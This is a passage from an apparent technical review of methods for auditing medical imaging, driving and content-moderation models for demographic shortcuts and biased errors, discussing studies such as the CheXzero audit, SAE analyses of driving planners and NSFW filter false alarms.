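Rates were even higher in some combined groups, such as Black women. Among women, the rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18–40 (25,350 images) and those over 80 (29,209 images).

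Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis, which is reporting disease in healthy patients. This suggests that the model gives some groups lower disease scores overall, much as in the invented example. Using a different cutoff for each group could narrow the gap in underdiagnosis, but it would cause more false alarms in the underdiagnosed groups.

The audit also covered 48 findings in PadChest, the Spanish collection. The rate of missed cases differed between women and men by more than five percentage points for 31 findings, and between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 findings. The largest gaps are less reliable. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes inserted through the neck) was 100 points, but only 163 images showed one, and each age group included only some of those patients.

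On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists but had larger gaps between demographic groups. This comparison is also imprecise for race. If the test set had the same share of Black patients as the full collection, it contained about 36 images of Black patients, and only those showing a given disease count towards the rate of missed cases for that disease.

A linear probe on CheXzero's embeddings recognised women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18–40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three other radiologists who looked at the same 480 images predicted sex fairly well, age less well and race only slightly better than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in the embeddings could explain the underdiagnosis, but their main analysis didn't test this by removing that information. The audit therefore gives good evidence that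 the model's errors are unequal, but much weaker evidence of the cause.

### ShortKit-ML: many tests on one set of embeddings

ShortKit-ML, the software from Cajas and colleagues, combines more than 20 ways of looking for demographic shortcuts. It treats a shortcut as a remaining connection between the embeddings E and a trait A among patients with the same diagnosis Y:

I(E; A | Y) > 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the embedding contains about the trait once the diagnosis is known. It does not measure whether the model uses that information.

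The software can't calculate this quantity exactly, so it uses linear probes, clustering, comparisons of error rates and other tests to approximate it or look for related problems. The risk score is the share of tests that raise a flag. Cajas and colleagues reason that agreement between different kinds of test should be more reliable than any single test.

The 12 tests were checked on artificial embeddings where the difference between groups was known. Three raised a flag even when there was no difference. Requiring at least seven flags eliminated these false alarms and still detected moderate differences, though it missed small ones.

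On chest X-rays, the results for race were less convincing than the raw counts suggest. Of 13 tests, six or seven flagged race on CheXpert, depending on the encoder, and five did on MIMIC-CXR. For RAD-DINO on MIMIC-CXR, three of those five tests always raise a flag. A fourth, which looks for patterns across the embedding's frequencies, always gave a false alarm on artificial embeddings of 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's embeddings have 768. Only the fifth, a clustering test, provides credible evidence.

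ShortKit-ML's linear probes flagged neither race nor age in any encoder, although other studies easily found age with linear probes. The probe test was probably too insensitive, so its failure to flag race is weak evidence that the encoders store race nonlinearly. The flags for age and race were also identical within each encoder, so the pattern of flags is little evidence of how an encoder stores either trait.

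### Mapping the evidence for a known trait

An auditor who already suspects that a detector uses sex still needs to find where in the image it gets the evidence. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing three networks: the detector under audit, a reference detector trained on data in which sex and disease are unrelated, and a network that predicts sex.

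For each X-ray, the program makes an attribution map from each network, divides it into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. Call the three lists of ranks u for the audited detector, w for the reference and v for the sex classifier. The program then calculates

shortcut alignment = corr(u − û, v − v̂)

where û and v̂ are the best linear predictions of u and v from w. Subtracting them removes what the reference detector also considers important. A high correlation means that the audited detector and the sex classifier still emphasise the same places.

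To draw each map, the program scales the two sets of differences to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies them square by square and keeps the positive products. It then groups the maps by recurring pattern, because the shortcut may appear in different places for different patients.

Achara and colleagues planted a shortcut between sex and pleural effusion in CheXpert. Of the 5,000 training images with pleural effusion, 4,500 showed women, and of the 5,000 without it, 4,500 showed men. The resulting vision transformer had an accuracy gap of 37 percentage points between its best and worst groups, compared with 10 for the reference model. Maps of the shortcut highlighted the breast shadow and areas below or outside the lungs, while maps of the disease highlighted the lungs.

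To test whether these locations mattered, the researchers weakened the transformer's features where the shortcut map was strong and strengthened them where the disease map was strong. The gap shrank by 12.8 points and accuracy rose by 3.2. Weakening features at shuffled locations did not change the gap, though that control left out the strengthening step. In a ResNet, weakening and strengthening features in the same way reduced the gap by only 0.1 points on average.

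A bright square on the maps can be one that was less important to both networks than expected, because the product of two negative differences is positive. Two differences of −1.5 give 2.25, the same as two differences of 1.5. The method also requires a fair reference detector, and a hospital that has one could use it instead of the faulty detector.

Race would be harder to map than sex. Gichoya and colleagues found information about race almost everywhere in the image, so a map might have no particular region to highlight.

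### Could concept discovery find a proxy first?

All these methods require labels for the trait, which many collections lack. Only two of the five collections in the CheXzero audit record race. Unsupervised concept discovery could be valuable if it found demographic proxies that subgroup testing had missed. Three cases come close, but none clearly does this.

The orange stickers that MONET's developers found in the skin archive may carry information about age, since doctors probably used them with children. But people, not the discovery method, suggested this link.

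SPELUNKA found that some encoders favoured Asian women and men in searches for "person". The searches used portrait collections with race labels, so an ordinary comparison of groups could have revealed the same bias.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) comes closest in radiology. It used a generative model to find visual attributes associated with a classifier's output, then asked a panel to interpret them. A classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays gave a lower probability of "Black" when the collarbone was higher relative to the top of the lungs. The panel suspected a link with portable X-ray machines, which doctors use for patients in bed and which tend to make the collarbone look higher. But the panel expected portable X-rays to raise the probability of "Black", the opposite of what they saw. The study also started with a race classifier,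 so it investigated the source of a known signal.

An SAE might learn a feature that tracks race, but a radiologist would not be able to name it by looking at the chest X-rays that activate it most. The auditor would need race labels for at least some of the images to recognise what the feature represented, and would still need a subgroup test to find out whether any group of patients was worse off.

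### Removing the information, and moving to another hospital

Yang and colleagues (2024) tried several ways to make chest X-ray classifiers fairer. Some gave more weight to small or poorly served groups during training. Others used adversarial training, in which a second network tries to predict a trait such as age, sex or race from the embedding, and the encoder learns to make that prediction difficult.

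These methods worked well on new patients from the original source. Models trained in the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Some of the fairer models closed this gap with little loss of AUC.

However, for "no finding", models with smaller error gaps between groups tended to have larger calibration gaps, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the disease. If disease rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier generally can't equalise both its error rates and its calibration. A hospital therefore has to decide which matters more for how its doctors use the score.

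Fairness also transferred unreliably to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared models' fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR with their gaps on images from elsewhere, for 16 combinations of task and trait. The correlation was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age, so the fairest models stayed fairest. But it was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so models that looked fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three others were positive but weak.

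A fix can fail to transfer because a new hospital affects groups differently. One model, trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding", had a gap of only 0.1 points between women and men in how often it called sick patients healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men:

new gap = 0.1 + (3.9 − 0.8) = 3.2 points

The original test results would not have shown this, because it depends on how the second hospital's patients and images differ from the first's.

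Developers often have to choose a model before they see the new hospital's data. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and trait. On average, picking the model whose embeddings encoded the least information about the trait led to smaller gaps between groups on the external datasets than picking the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial training also transferred better on average than the other methods. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, are far too small for 42 combinations and seem to come from treating 1,000 resamples of the results as separate data. The averages are still a reason to prefer models that encode the trait more weakly when there is no other evidence.

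That advice applies to networks whose encoder can change during training. Kim and colleagues left the encoders frozen and subtracted age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) from their embeddings. The subtraction removed information useful for diagnosis, lowering the disease classifiers' AUC by 0.026, but on average it did not narrow the gaps between sexes or between age groups.

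Adding demographic information has also given mixed results. In the CheXzero audit, naming the patient's group in the text prompt reduced the gaps for "no finding" and lung opacity but not for pneumonia. A hospital that tries any of these fixes therefore needs to count missed cases in each group of its own patients, and repeat the count when its scanners or patients change.

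## Learned correlations in driving models

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a path for the car to follow. Older systems used separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route, so engineers could test each one. An end-to-end model has fewer intermediate outputs to check, which makes a learned shortcut harder to locate.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small model of this kind. A frozen image encoder converts the front camera's picture into a grid of vectors. A separate vector, called the query, starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration over the past four seconds and a route command (left, right or straight). The query then collects information from the image vectors over four layers. The model uses the result to generate 50 candidate paths for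 the next five seconds, predicts how far each will be from the path the human driver took, and picks the one with the lowest predicted error.

### Why copying drivers teaches shortcuts

Many driving models learn by imitation, so training rewards them for matching what a recorded driver did. The car's current motion is a strong predictor of what the driver does next. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second and includes a 30-second wait at a red light. In 299 of those 300 frames, the car is still stationary one frame later. A model that always repeats the current motion would be right in 99.7% of these frames without using the light at all, but on the road it would never start moving again after a stop.

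*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this the inertia problem. In the related copycat problem, a model given a history of observations learns to repeat its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as a widespread form of causal confusion, in which a model treats something that accompanies the driver's action as the cause of that action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that, because of this confusion, giving a model more information can make it perform worse.

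Open-loop tests, which are common, can hide a driving model's reliance on learned correlations. In these tests, the model plans a path from each recorded moment, and the score measures how far that path is from the human's. The model's mistakes never affect what it sees next. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier findings that a car's past motion alone is enough to do well on such tests. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the model's plan, so small errors can build up.

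A planner has to know the car's speed to work out where the car can be in three seconds. Speed becomes a shortcut when the planner relies on it for an answer that depends on the traffic light. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an early remedy, which was to train the network to predict the car's speed as an extra task. But according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each version of the problem has so far needed its own fix or costly corrections from an expert while the model is running.

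Gagvani and colleagues trained an SAE on their planner's final query to find out how much the planner depended on the image. They ran 9,000 images through the planner, combining each with three route commands and two driving histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the SAE features, the route command for 26.1% and the driving history for 24.0%. Combinations of inputs accounted for the rest, and those involving the image made up 18.5%. These shares depend on the inputs chosen, since two histories that differed more would have given driving history a larger share.

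When the researchers edited a green light to red, the planner switched from driving on to a full stop. When they added a stop sign to another scene, it planned a shorter path. They then checked whether the features that responded to such edits also controlled braking. Increasing a feature changed braking in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edits and its effect on braking was only 0.172, so the response is a poor predictor of the effect. All these tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether the car would set off again after stopping.

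### From features to driving scores

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used SAEs to audit two existing planners, GTRS and iPad, which both score candidate paths and choose the best. The audit used NAVSIM, a benchmark that evaluates planned paths in recorded traffic. Its overall score combines measures such as progress along the route, staying on the road, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. GTRS predicts each measure with a separate output head, which makes it easier to audit than iPad, whose scorer focuses on the overall score.

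They placed the SAE just before the scorer, where each candidate path has its own vector combining information from the cameras, the car's motion and the route command. The scorer works from this vector, so the SAE features are one step away from the decision. For GTRS, they chose an SAE with 256 features, of which up to 64 could be active for any one path.

Motzkus and Bernhard named the features by looking at the scenes that activated each one most, grouping features that tended to be active together, and making heatmaps for individual features. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other traffic, and a third to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead, but differently depending on its distance, type and colour. The researchers caution that heatmaps help little with features for the weather or the car's own speed.

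They also removed the planners' inputs one at a time. Removing iPad's rear camera did not change the features, and the planner's output had no measurable gradient with respect to that camera's image. The planner had apparently learned not to use the camera, probably because it didn't need the rear view to fit the training data. Engineers counting on the rear camera to make lane changes safer would need to know this, even though it isn't a shortcut.

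The next step was to trace which features affected which heads. For feature i and head h, the program first computes an attribution like the one Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues used for CLIP, but relative to the feature's average instead of zero:

α(h, i) = ∂fₕ/∂zᵢ × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

where fₕ is the head's output, zᵢ is the feature's activation and z̄ᵢ is its average over the dataset. The program then checks the most influential features directly by setting each to its average, running the scorer again and recording the average size of the change. Finally, it discards links that are weak compared with the strongest link to the same head.

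The "car ahead" features influenced all the heads. Some of these links make sense: a car ahead limits progress, and the features' influence on the collision heads grew substantially when the researchers traced paths that would probably hit the car. The link to traffic-light compliance is more suspicious. One of the features, number 58, affected this score even though a car ahead does not directly indicate the colour of the light. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that GTRS learned to associate a close car ahead with compliance because the two often occur together at junctions.

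This could be dangerous if the car ahead ran a red light and the planner followed it. But the association isn't entirely spurious, because a car stopped at the line also blocks the car behind it. The tracing can't show whether the planner treats the stopped car as a sign of a red light or as an obstacle. It also used only the ten scenes that activated each feature most, so it doesn't show how often the link matters in ordinary traffic. A more direct test would change the light while keeping the car ahead, then remove the car while keeping the light.

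### A better score or a slower car?

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by removing three features. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it and also influenced several heads. The table shows the effect of setting all three to zero.

| Measure | SAE inserted | Three features removed |
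|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The edited planner also beat the original GTRS planner, which has no SAE and scored 0.524 overall. The scores come from NAVSIM's rules rather than the planner's own predictions, so the chosen paths were better by the benchmark's standard.

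They also drove more cautiously. Progress fell by 0.10, or about 16%, and a car that covers less ground in a few seconds has less chance to leave the road or hit something. Caution alone could therefore explain much of the improvement. Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the three features represent, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing a particular shortcut. Feature 58, which they linked to a suspicious correlation, was not among the three. Traffic-light compliance was already so close to its maximum that this benchmark could hardly have shown an improvement in it anyway.

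A useful control would be to make the original planner favour shorter paths until its progress also fell to 0.538. If its other scores rose as much as in the table, then driving more slowly could produce the same gains as the ablation.

Another missing control is to remove three random features that are about as active as the ones ablated. This matters because inserting an SAE can change the score a lot even without removing any features. Motzkus and Bernhard tried five standard top-k SAEs on GTRS. Each explained at least 96.5% of the variance in the vectors, but their overall scores ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. The best of them, with 1,024 features, beat the original planner by 0.028 with no features removed, so small reconstruction errors can change the score by as much as the ablation did. An archetypal SAE, a design meant to be more stable, scored only 0.151.

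Until someone runs these controls, the safest conclusion is that the ablation made GTRS more cautious in a way that raises its NAVSIM score. The three features may also have carried a harmful correlation, but the experiment doesn't show this.

### Preventing crashes in driving world models

Driving world models both choose the car's actions and predict how the scene will develop. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts in three of these models. Each feature they used is a block of up to four directions instead of one, so a concept such as "car" can vary in appearance. A block can also spread over neighbouring parts of the image, which suits large objects such as roads.

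The researchers used labelled driving scenes to test how well the best-matching block located each type of object. With dictionaries trained on a small set of scenes, the average F1 score was 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars and only 0.05 for traffic lights. An auditor looking for a single traffic-light feature would probably not find a usable one, even if the model relied on traffic lights.

They then examined 16 cases in which two of the models planned a path that would cause a crash in simulation. For each case, they searched for a change to one or two blocks that would prevent the crash, and tested the chosen change in three runs with different random noise. In 11 cases, the edited model avoided an at-fault collision in every run. In just six of those cases, it also passed all the other checks in every run, such as staying on the road and driving comfortably.

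In one case, the model was about to hit a box truck. Adding a direction within a block associated with cars slowed the approach and prevented the collision, while three random directions within the same block did not. The random directions are a better control than Motzkus and Bernhard had, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers had fitted the successful direction on another scene specifically to make the car slow down. That made it much more likely than a random direction to prevent a crash. The edit was also about ten times as large as the original activation. In another case, removing a block associated with roads prevented a crash, but so did one of three random rotations of that block.

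These experiments show that changing the blocks can change the planned path. They are weak evidence that the blocks caused the original crashes, because an edit that strongly favours braking could prevent many collisions, whatever their cause. Tao and colleagues also chose the edits using the same scenes on which they reported success. Each test covered a single four-second plan, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting.

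### CausalVAD: changing the training instead

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, tried to prevent misleading correlations during training. They started from VAD, a planner that represents road users and map elements as separate vectors. Their method is based on a standard formula from causal statistics:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z)

Here Y is the driving decision, S is what the model represents about the scene, and z is a context that affects both. The term do(S) means setting S deliberately instead of observing it.

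Suppose S is "the car ahead is braking" and Y is "brake". In an invented dataset, drivers brake in response 90% of the time at junctions and 60% elsewhere. Junctions account for 80% of the scenes with a braking car, so drivers brake in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of those scenes. But junctions account for only 20% of all scenes, so the formula gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. It weights each context by how common it is overall, so the effect of the junction is no longer attributed to the braking car.

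Real driving data lack a complete list of contexts, so Tang and colleagues approximated one by clustering the vectors of an already trained VAD into 19 typical patterns. They then added modules that estimate which part of a vector is predictable from these patterns and subtract some of that part, and trained the whole network from scratch.

They gave the new planner false speeds to test whether it relied less on the car's own motion. The table compares the planner's average path error with that of VAD-tiny, the version of VAD they used as a baseline.

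| Speed given to the planner | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 m | 2.84 m |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 4.08 m | 3.26 m |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |

Tang and colleagues conclude that CausalVAD depends less on the speed shortcut, because setting the speed to zero increased its error by fewer metres than the other planner's. But CausalVAD also started with a smaller error, and both planners' errors grew to about nine times their original size, so the evidence for reduced dependence is weak. The test also can't distinguish a shortcut from legitimate use of speed, since a good planner should plan a different path for a stationary car.

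CausalVAD's results on turns are more encouraging. About three quarters of the dataset's scenes show a car driving straight, which could teach a model to go straight by default. Error fell from 0.75 m with VAD-tiny to 0.55 m with CausalVAD on straight sections, and from 1.07 m to 0.69 m on turns. In a closed-loop simulator, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 19.4%. These improvements are consistent with weaker shortcuts, but the added modules might also help for other reasons. Replacing the 19 patterns with random ones would show whether the contexts matter. The method also doesn't identify which correlations it weakens, so an auditor would still have to test for each one.

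### Counting the pedestrians a detector misses

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) found one of the clearest faults in driving software without looking inside a network. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, they tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images and counted how many people each one missed. Two annotators had labelled the pedestrians' apparent age and gender, and one of the datasets already had labels for skin tone. The test included only people at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. The table shows the average share of pedestrians the detectors missed.

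| Group | Missed | Compared with | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.9% | Adults | 23.8% |
| Women | 21.5% | Men | 20.3% |
| Women at night | 36.6% | Men at night | 33.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | Lighter skin | 30.2% |

Every detector missed children far more often than adults, and the averages understate the relative gap for some of the better detectors. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 5.2% of adults but 26.1% of children, five times the rate. The overall difference between women and men was not significant, but at night six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men. The images included only 591 children, about 70 of them at night, so the nighttime figures for children are much less precise.

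Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because children look smaller in the images. They found that missed pedestrians tended to be small, but did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. If the gap disappeared in that comparison, the best fix would be to improve detection of small figures in general. If it remained, the detectors might need more training images of children.

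An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found that detectors did worse on children. As with race in X-rays, finding a feature for "child" would not have replaced a subgroup test. The labelling is easier here, though, because annotators can usually see whether a pedestrian is a child.

### A worker and an excavator

Safety systems can also learn to associate two objects appearing together with danger. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, asked two vision-language models whether a worker on a construction site was close enough to an excavator to be struck. Each of 355 pairs of pictures showed the same worker and scene, with the worker pasted near the excavator in one picture and far from it in the other. Qwen2.5-VL reported a hazard in 74% of the pictures where the worker was far away, and InternVL3.5 reported one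 in all of them.

When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's false-alarm rate fell to 11%, so the combination of worker and excavator usually triggered the false alarms. InternVL still reported a hazard every time, which suggests that the excavator and the wording of the question were enough to trigger an alarm. In both models, adding a distant worker raised the hazard score two to three times as much as moving that worker into the danger zone.

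Linear probes showed that the models did encode distance, distinguishing near from far pictures with an AUC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. Here too, the probe outperformed single features, as the best single SAE feature in Qwen reached an AUC of only 0.548.

Zhou also compared each attempted repair with simply raising the threshold for reporting a hazard, a control similar to the slower-driving one missing from Motzkus and Bernhard's experiment. Removing attention heads or neurons did no better than raising the threshold. The only repair that clearly did better used a probe to estimate the worker's distance and adjusted Qwen's activations only when the worker seemed far away. It correctly cleared 58% of the pictures with distant workers, while a threshold that caught the same share of real hazards cleared 36%. However, the probe performed close to chance on unedited photographs,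 so this repair isn't ready for use on a real site.

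## Harmful images and content moderation

Content moderation systems screen pictures for nudity, violence, hate symbols and other material that a platform doesn't allow. Some are small classifiers built on CLIP embeddings. An auditor can check which harmful categories the encoder recognises and whether it makes harmful associations, such as linking a religion with terrorism. The filter may also have learned to treat something harmless, such as a woman's face, as a sign of nudity. An auditor can test for this most directly by running the filter on harmless pictures and counting the ones it flags.

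### Links between groups and threats

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported harmful links inside OpenAI's first CLIP models in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of the image encoder. For each neuron, they looked at the photographs and the images of printed English words that activated it most, and at pictures optimised to activate it. They called many neurons multimodal because each responded to one subject in several forms. A Spider-Man neuron, for example, responded to photographs of the costume, drawings and the printed word "spider".

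Some neurons associated regions or groups with threats. One responded to printed words such as "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", but also to "Islam" and "Muslim". An "illegal immigration" neuron responded to Latin American countries. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the study, also describes a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Looking at a single neuron can be misleading, so Goh and colleagues also compared the encoder's activations for pictures of different printed words. These pictures all look somewhat alike, and the raw cosine similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was about 0.98, so they subtracted the average activation over 10,000 words. "Muslims" still had a similarity of 0.52 to "Terrorist", the highest of any word that did not contain "terror".

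This is good evidence that CLIP links the written words. It doesn't show that a photograph of a Muslim gets a higher score for "terrorist", which would matter more in a moderation system. Goh and colleagues called such neurons a warning sign but cautioned that they don't necessarily make a network prejudiced. The absence of a neuron for a concept also doesn't show that CLIP can't recognise it. OpenAI found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there.

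The study also shows why an auditor should look beyond a neuron's top images. The researchers examined a neuron for part of Africa and labelled more than 400 pictures that activated it to different degrees. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations were much more common and mostly reflected the ethnicity of the people in the pictures. An auditor who saw only the top images would have called it a country neuron and missed its more common response to ethnicity.

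Later work has looked for the source of such links in the training data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs that developers have used to train many CLIP models. Software located nearly 200 million people in the pictures and labelled their perceived gender and race or ethnicity. The researchers then selected pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share with its share of the whole collection:

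change = (share among crime captions / share overall) − 1

The change was +206% for people labelled Middle Eastern, +51% for Black people, +57% for men, and −22% for both White and East Asian people. A person pictured with a crime word in the caption could be a victim or a police officer rather than a suspect. The racial labels are also uncertain, although the labelling program agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

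Girrbach and colleagues also used SAEs to find topics that were unusually common for each group. They trained the SAEs on embeddings of captions that a vision-language model had written for each person. The top topics included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and assault and injury for Black men. The captioning model's own biases may have contributed to these results.

To see whether CLIP picks up such patterns, the researchers turned to gender. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", they measured how often the matching pictures showed women rather than men. They then measured the encoder's association:

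d = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation

A linear fit explained 57–71% of the variation in d, depending on the test photographs, and results were similar across 12 CLIP models. This means that CLIP tends to associate women with the roles in which the training pictures mostly show women. Balancing the captions would not necessarily remove the share of the bias that the fit explains.

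The same analysis was inconclusive for race, because too few captions combined these roles with pictures of non-white people. The crime captions are therefore a plausible source of racial associations in CLIP, but nobody has shown how much they contribute. Researchers have since tested newer models for such associations. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compared how positively or negatively CLIP models represent groups defined by race, gender and age, and *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested multilingual CLIP models for stereotypes about criminality.

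### What nudity filters flag by mistake

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three filters for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images. The term usually refers to sexual content but can include violence.

- NSFW-CNN is a convolutional network that sorts pictures into five categories. It flags a picture if the score for "porn" exceeds 0.7.
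- CLIP-classifier is a small network on top of a frozen CLIP encoder. It learned from about 242,000 web pictures and also uses a threshold of 0.7.
- CLIP-distance compares a picture's CLIP embedding with the text embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts and flags the picture if any of them is close enough. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses it to block unsafe outputs.

Leu and colleagues ran the filters on two collections of photographs of people: Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO, which shows everyday scenes. They treated every picture as safe, so each flag counted as a false alarm. For comparison, they used 11,685 pictures without people. The table shows the share of pictures each filter flagged. The 0.09% for NSFW-CNN is calculated from the 10 pictures without people that it flagged; the paper prints 0.397%, which doesn't match that count.

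| Filter | No people | Women, GCC | Men, GCC | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP-classifier | 0.01% | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| CLIP-distance | 1.12% | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

CLIP-classifier flagged only one picture without people, but it flagged nearly one in five GCC pictures of women, 28 times the rate for men. The GCC figures may exaggerate its bias, because GCC's looser rules may have let in more borderline pictures, and more of the women than the men may be wearing swimwear or underwear. But CLIP-classifier also flagged women more than six times as often as men in MSCOCO's everyday scenes, so borderline pictures probably don't explain the whole gap.

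Such a gap can distort any dataset a developer cleans with the filter. The GCC sample contained 7,069 pictures of men and 4,037 of women, or 1.75 men for every woman. If CLIP-classifier removed everything it flagged, about 7,022 pictures of men and 3,289 of women would remain, a ratio of 2.14, and an encoder trained on the cleaned data would learn from an even smaller share of pictures of women.

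All three filters also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. The results for age depended on the filter. On GCC, CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3% of pictures of people aged 15–29 but only 1.2% of pictures of children, while CLIP-distance flagged 6.8% for people aged 15–29 and 9.1% for children. The audit examined each trait separately, so some of these gaps could have the same cause. For example, if the pictures of people aged 15–29 showed more women, a gender gap alone would produce an age gap.

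Leu and colleagues made heatmaps to see what triggered the false alarms. For the two CLIP-based filters, they hid random parts of each picture and recorded how the score changed. CLIP-classifier depended mainly on faces, especially women's. In one picture, the most important area was a woman's face, although the man beside her showed much more skin. CLIP-distance flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, even in pictures without people. Its developers have not disclosed the 17 concepts it uses, but the embeddings of some may be close to those of food with similar shapes.

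The food pictures are convincing because they contain little else that could have triggered the filter. The evidence about faces is weaker because heatmaps can highlight an area that has little effect on the filter's decision. A better test would replace only the face, leave the clothes and pose unchanged, and count how many decisions change.

The audit measured only false alarms, so a filter that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly. Leu and colleagues did not measure how many unsafe images the filters missed because they lacked a reliable set of such images and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping one. *UnsafeBench* (2024) partly addressed this problem with 10,000 labelled images, real and AI-generated, covering 11 categories of unsafe content. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* generated 36,000 unsafe images in varied contexts and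 found that classifiers, including general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual ones.

Benchmark labels can be wrong too. In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found inconsistent or disputed labels in five popular NSFW image datasets, and the maintainers of two have confirmed corrections. If a benchmark's labels have the same bias as a filter, mistakes caused by that bias will count as correct.

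Researchers also use these filters to study image generators. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) applied a standard NSFW detector to AI-generated portraits to compare how often a generator sexualises women and men of different races. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) cautions that such detectors may flag some identities or bodies more than others. Leu and colleagues' results show that CLIP-classifier could report a large difference between a generator's pictures of women and men even if they were equally harmless. Such a study therefore needs the detector's false-alarm rate for each group, measured on pictures that people have checked.

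### Locating sexual and violent content inside an encoder

The most detailed evidence on how encoders represent unsafe categories comes from text. Image generators often use CLIP's text encoder to process the user's prompt. In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads in this encoder that respond to sexual, violent or hateful prompts. They collected more than 35,000 prompts, some harmless, some openly unsafe and some generated by attack methods to get past filters.

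If zᵢ is the vector for word i, αᵢ is the attention a head gives it and W is the head's value-output matrix, the head's contribution to the encoder's summary of the prompt is

c = Σᵢ αᵢ W zᵢ

For each head, Wang and colleagues compared the contributions from harmless and unsafe prompts and found the direction that best represented the difference. They scored new prompts by how far their contributions extended in that direction, then combined the scores from all heads. The method was more than 95% accurate on every dataset they tried.

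One head separated violent and hateful prompts, but not sexual ones, from harmless prompts. Another separated sexual and hateful prompts but not violent ones. An auditor who looked for a single "unsafe" head could therefore miss an entire category.

The encoder's final embeddings of harmless and unsafe prompts overlapped considerably. For instance, two sentences about a woman on a beach could have similar embeddings even though only one described her as naked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unsafe signal mixes with everything else in the prompt when the encoder combines its heads. Suppose that, along some direction, one head contributes 2 units for unsafe prompts and 0 for harmless ones, while the other heads' total contribution varies with a standard deviation of 5. The 2-unit difference is obvious in the one head, but it is only 0.4 standard deviations in the sum.

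However, the overlap may be less severe than it looks. The researchers judged it from a map showing only the directions in which the embeddings varied most, and prompts that overlap there may be easy to separate in another direction. A linear probe on the full embedding would better test what information the encoder loses.

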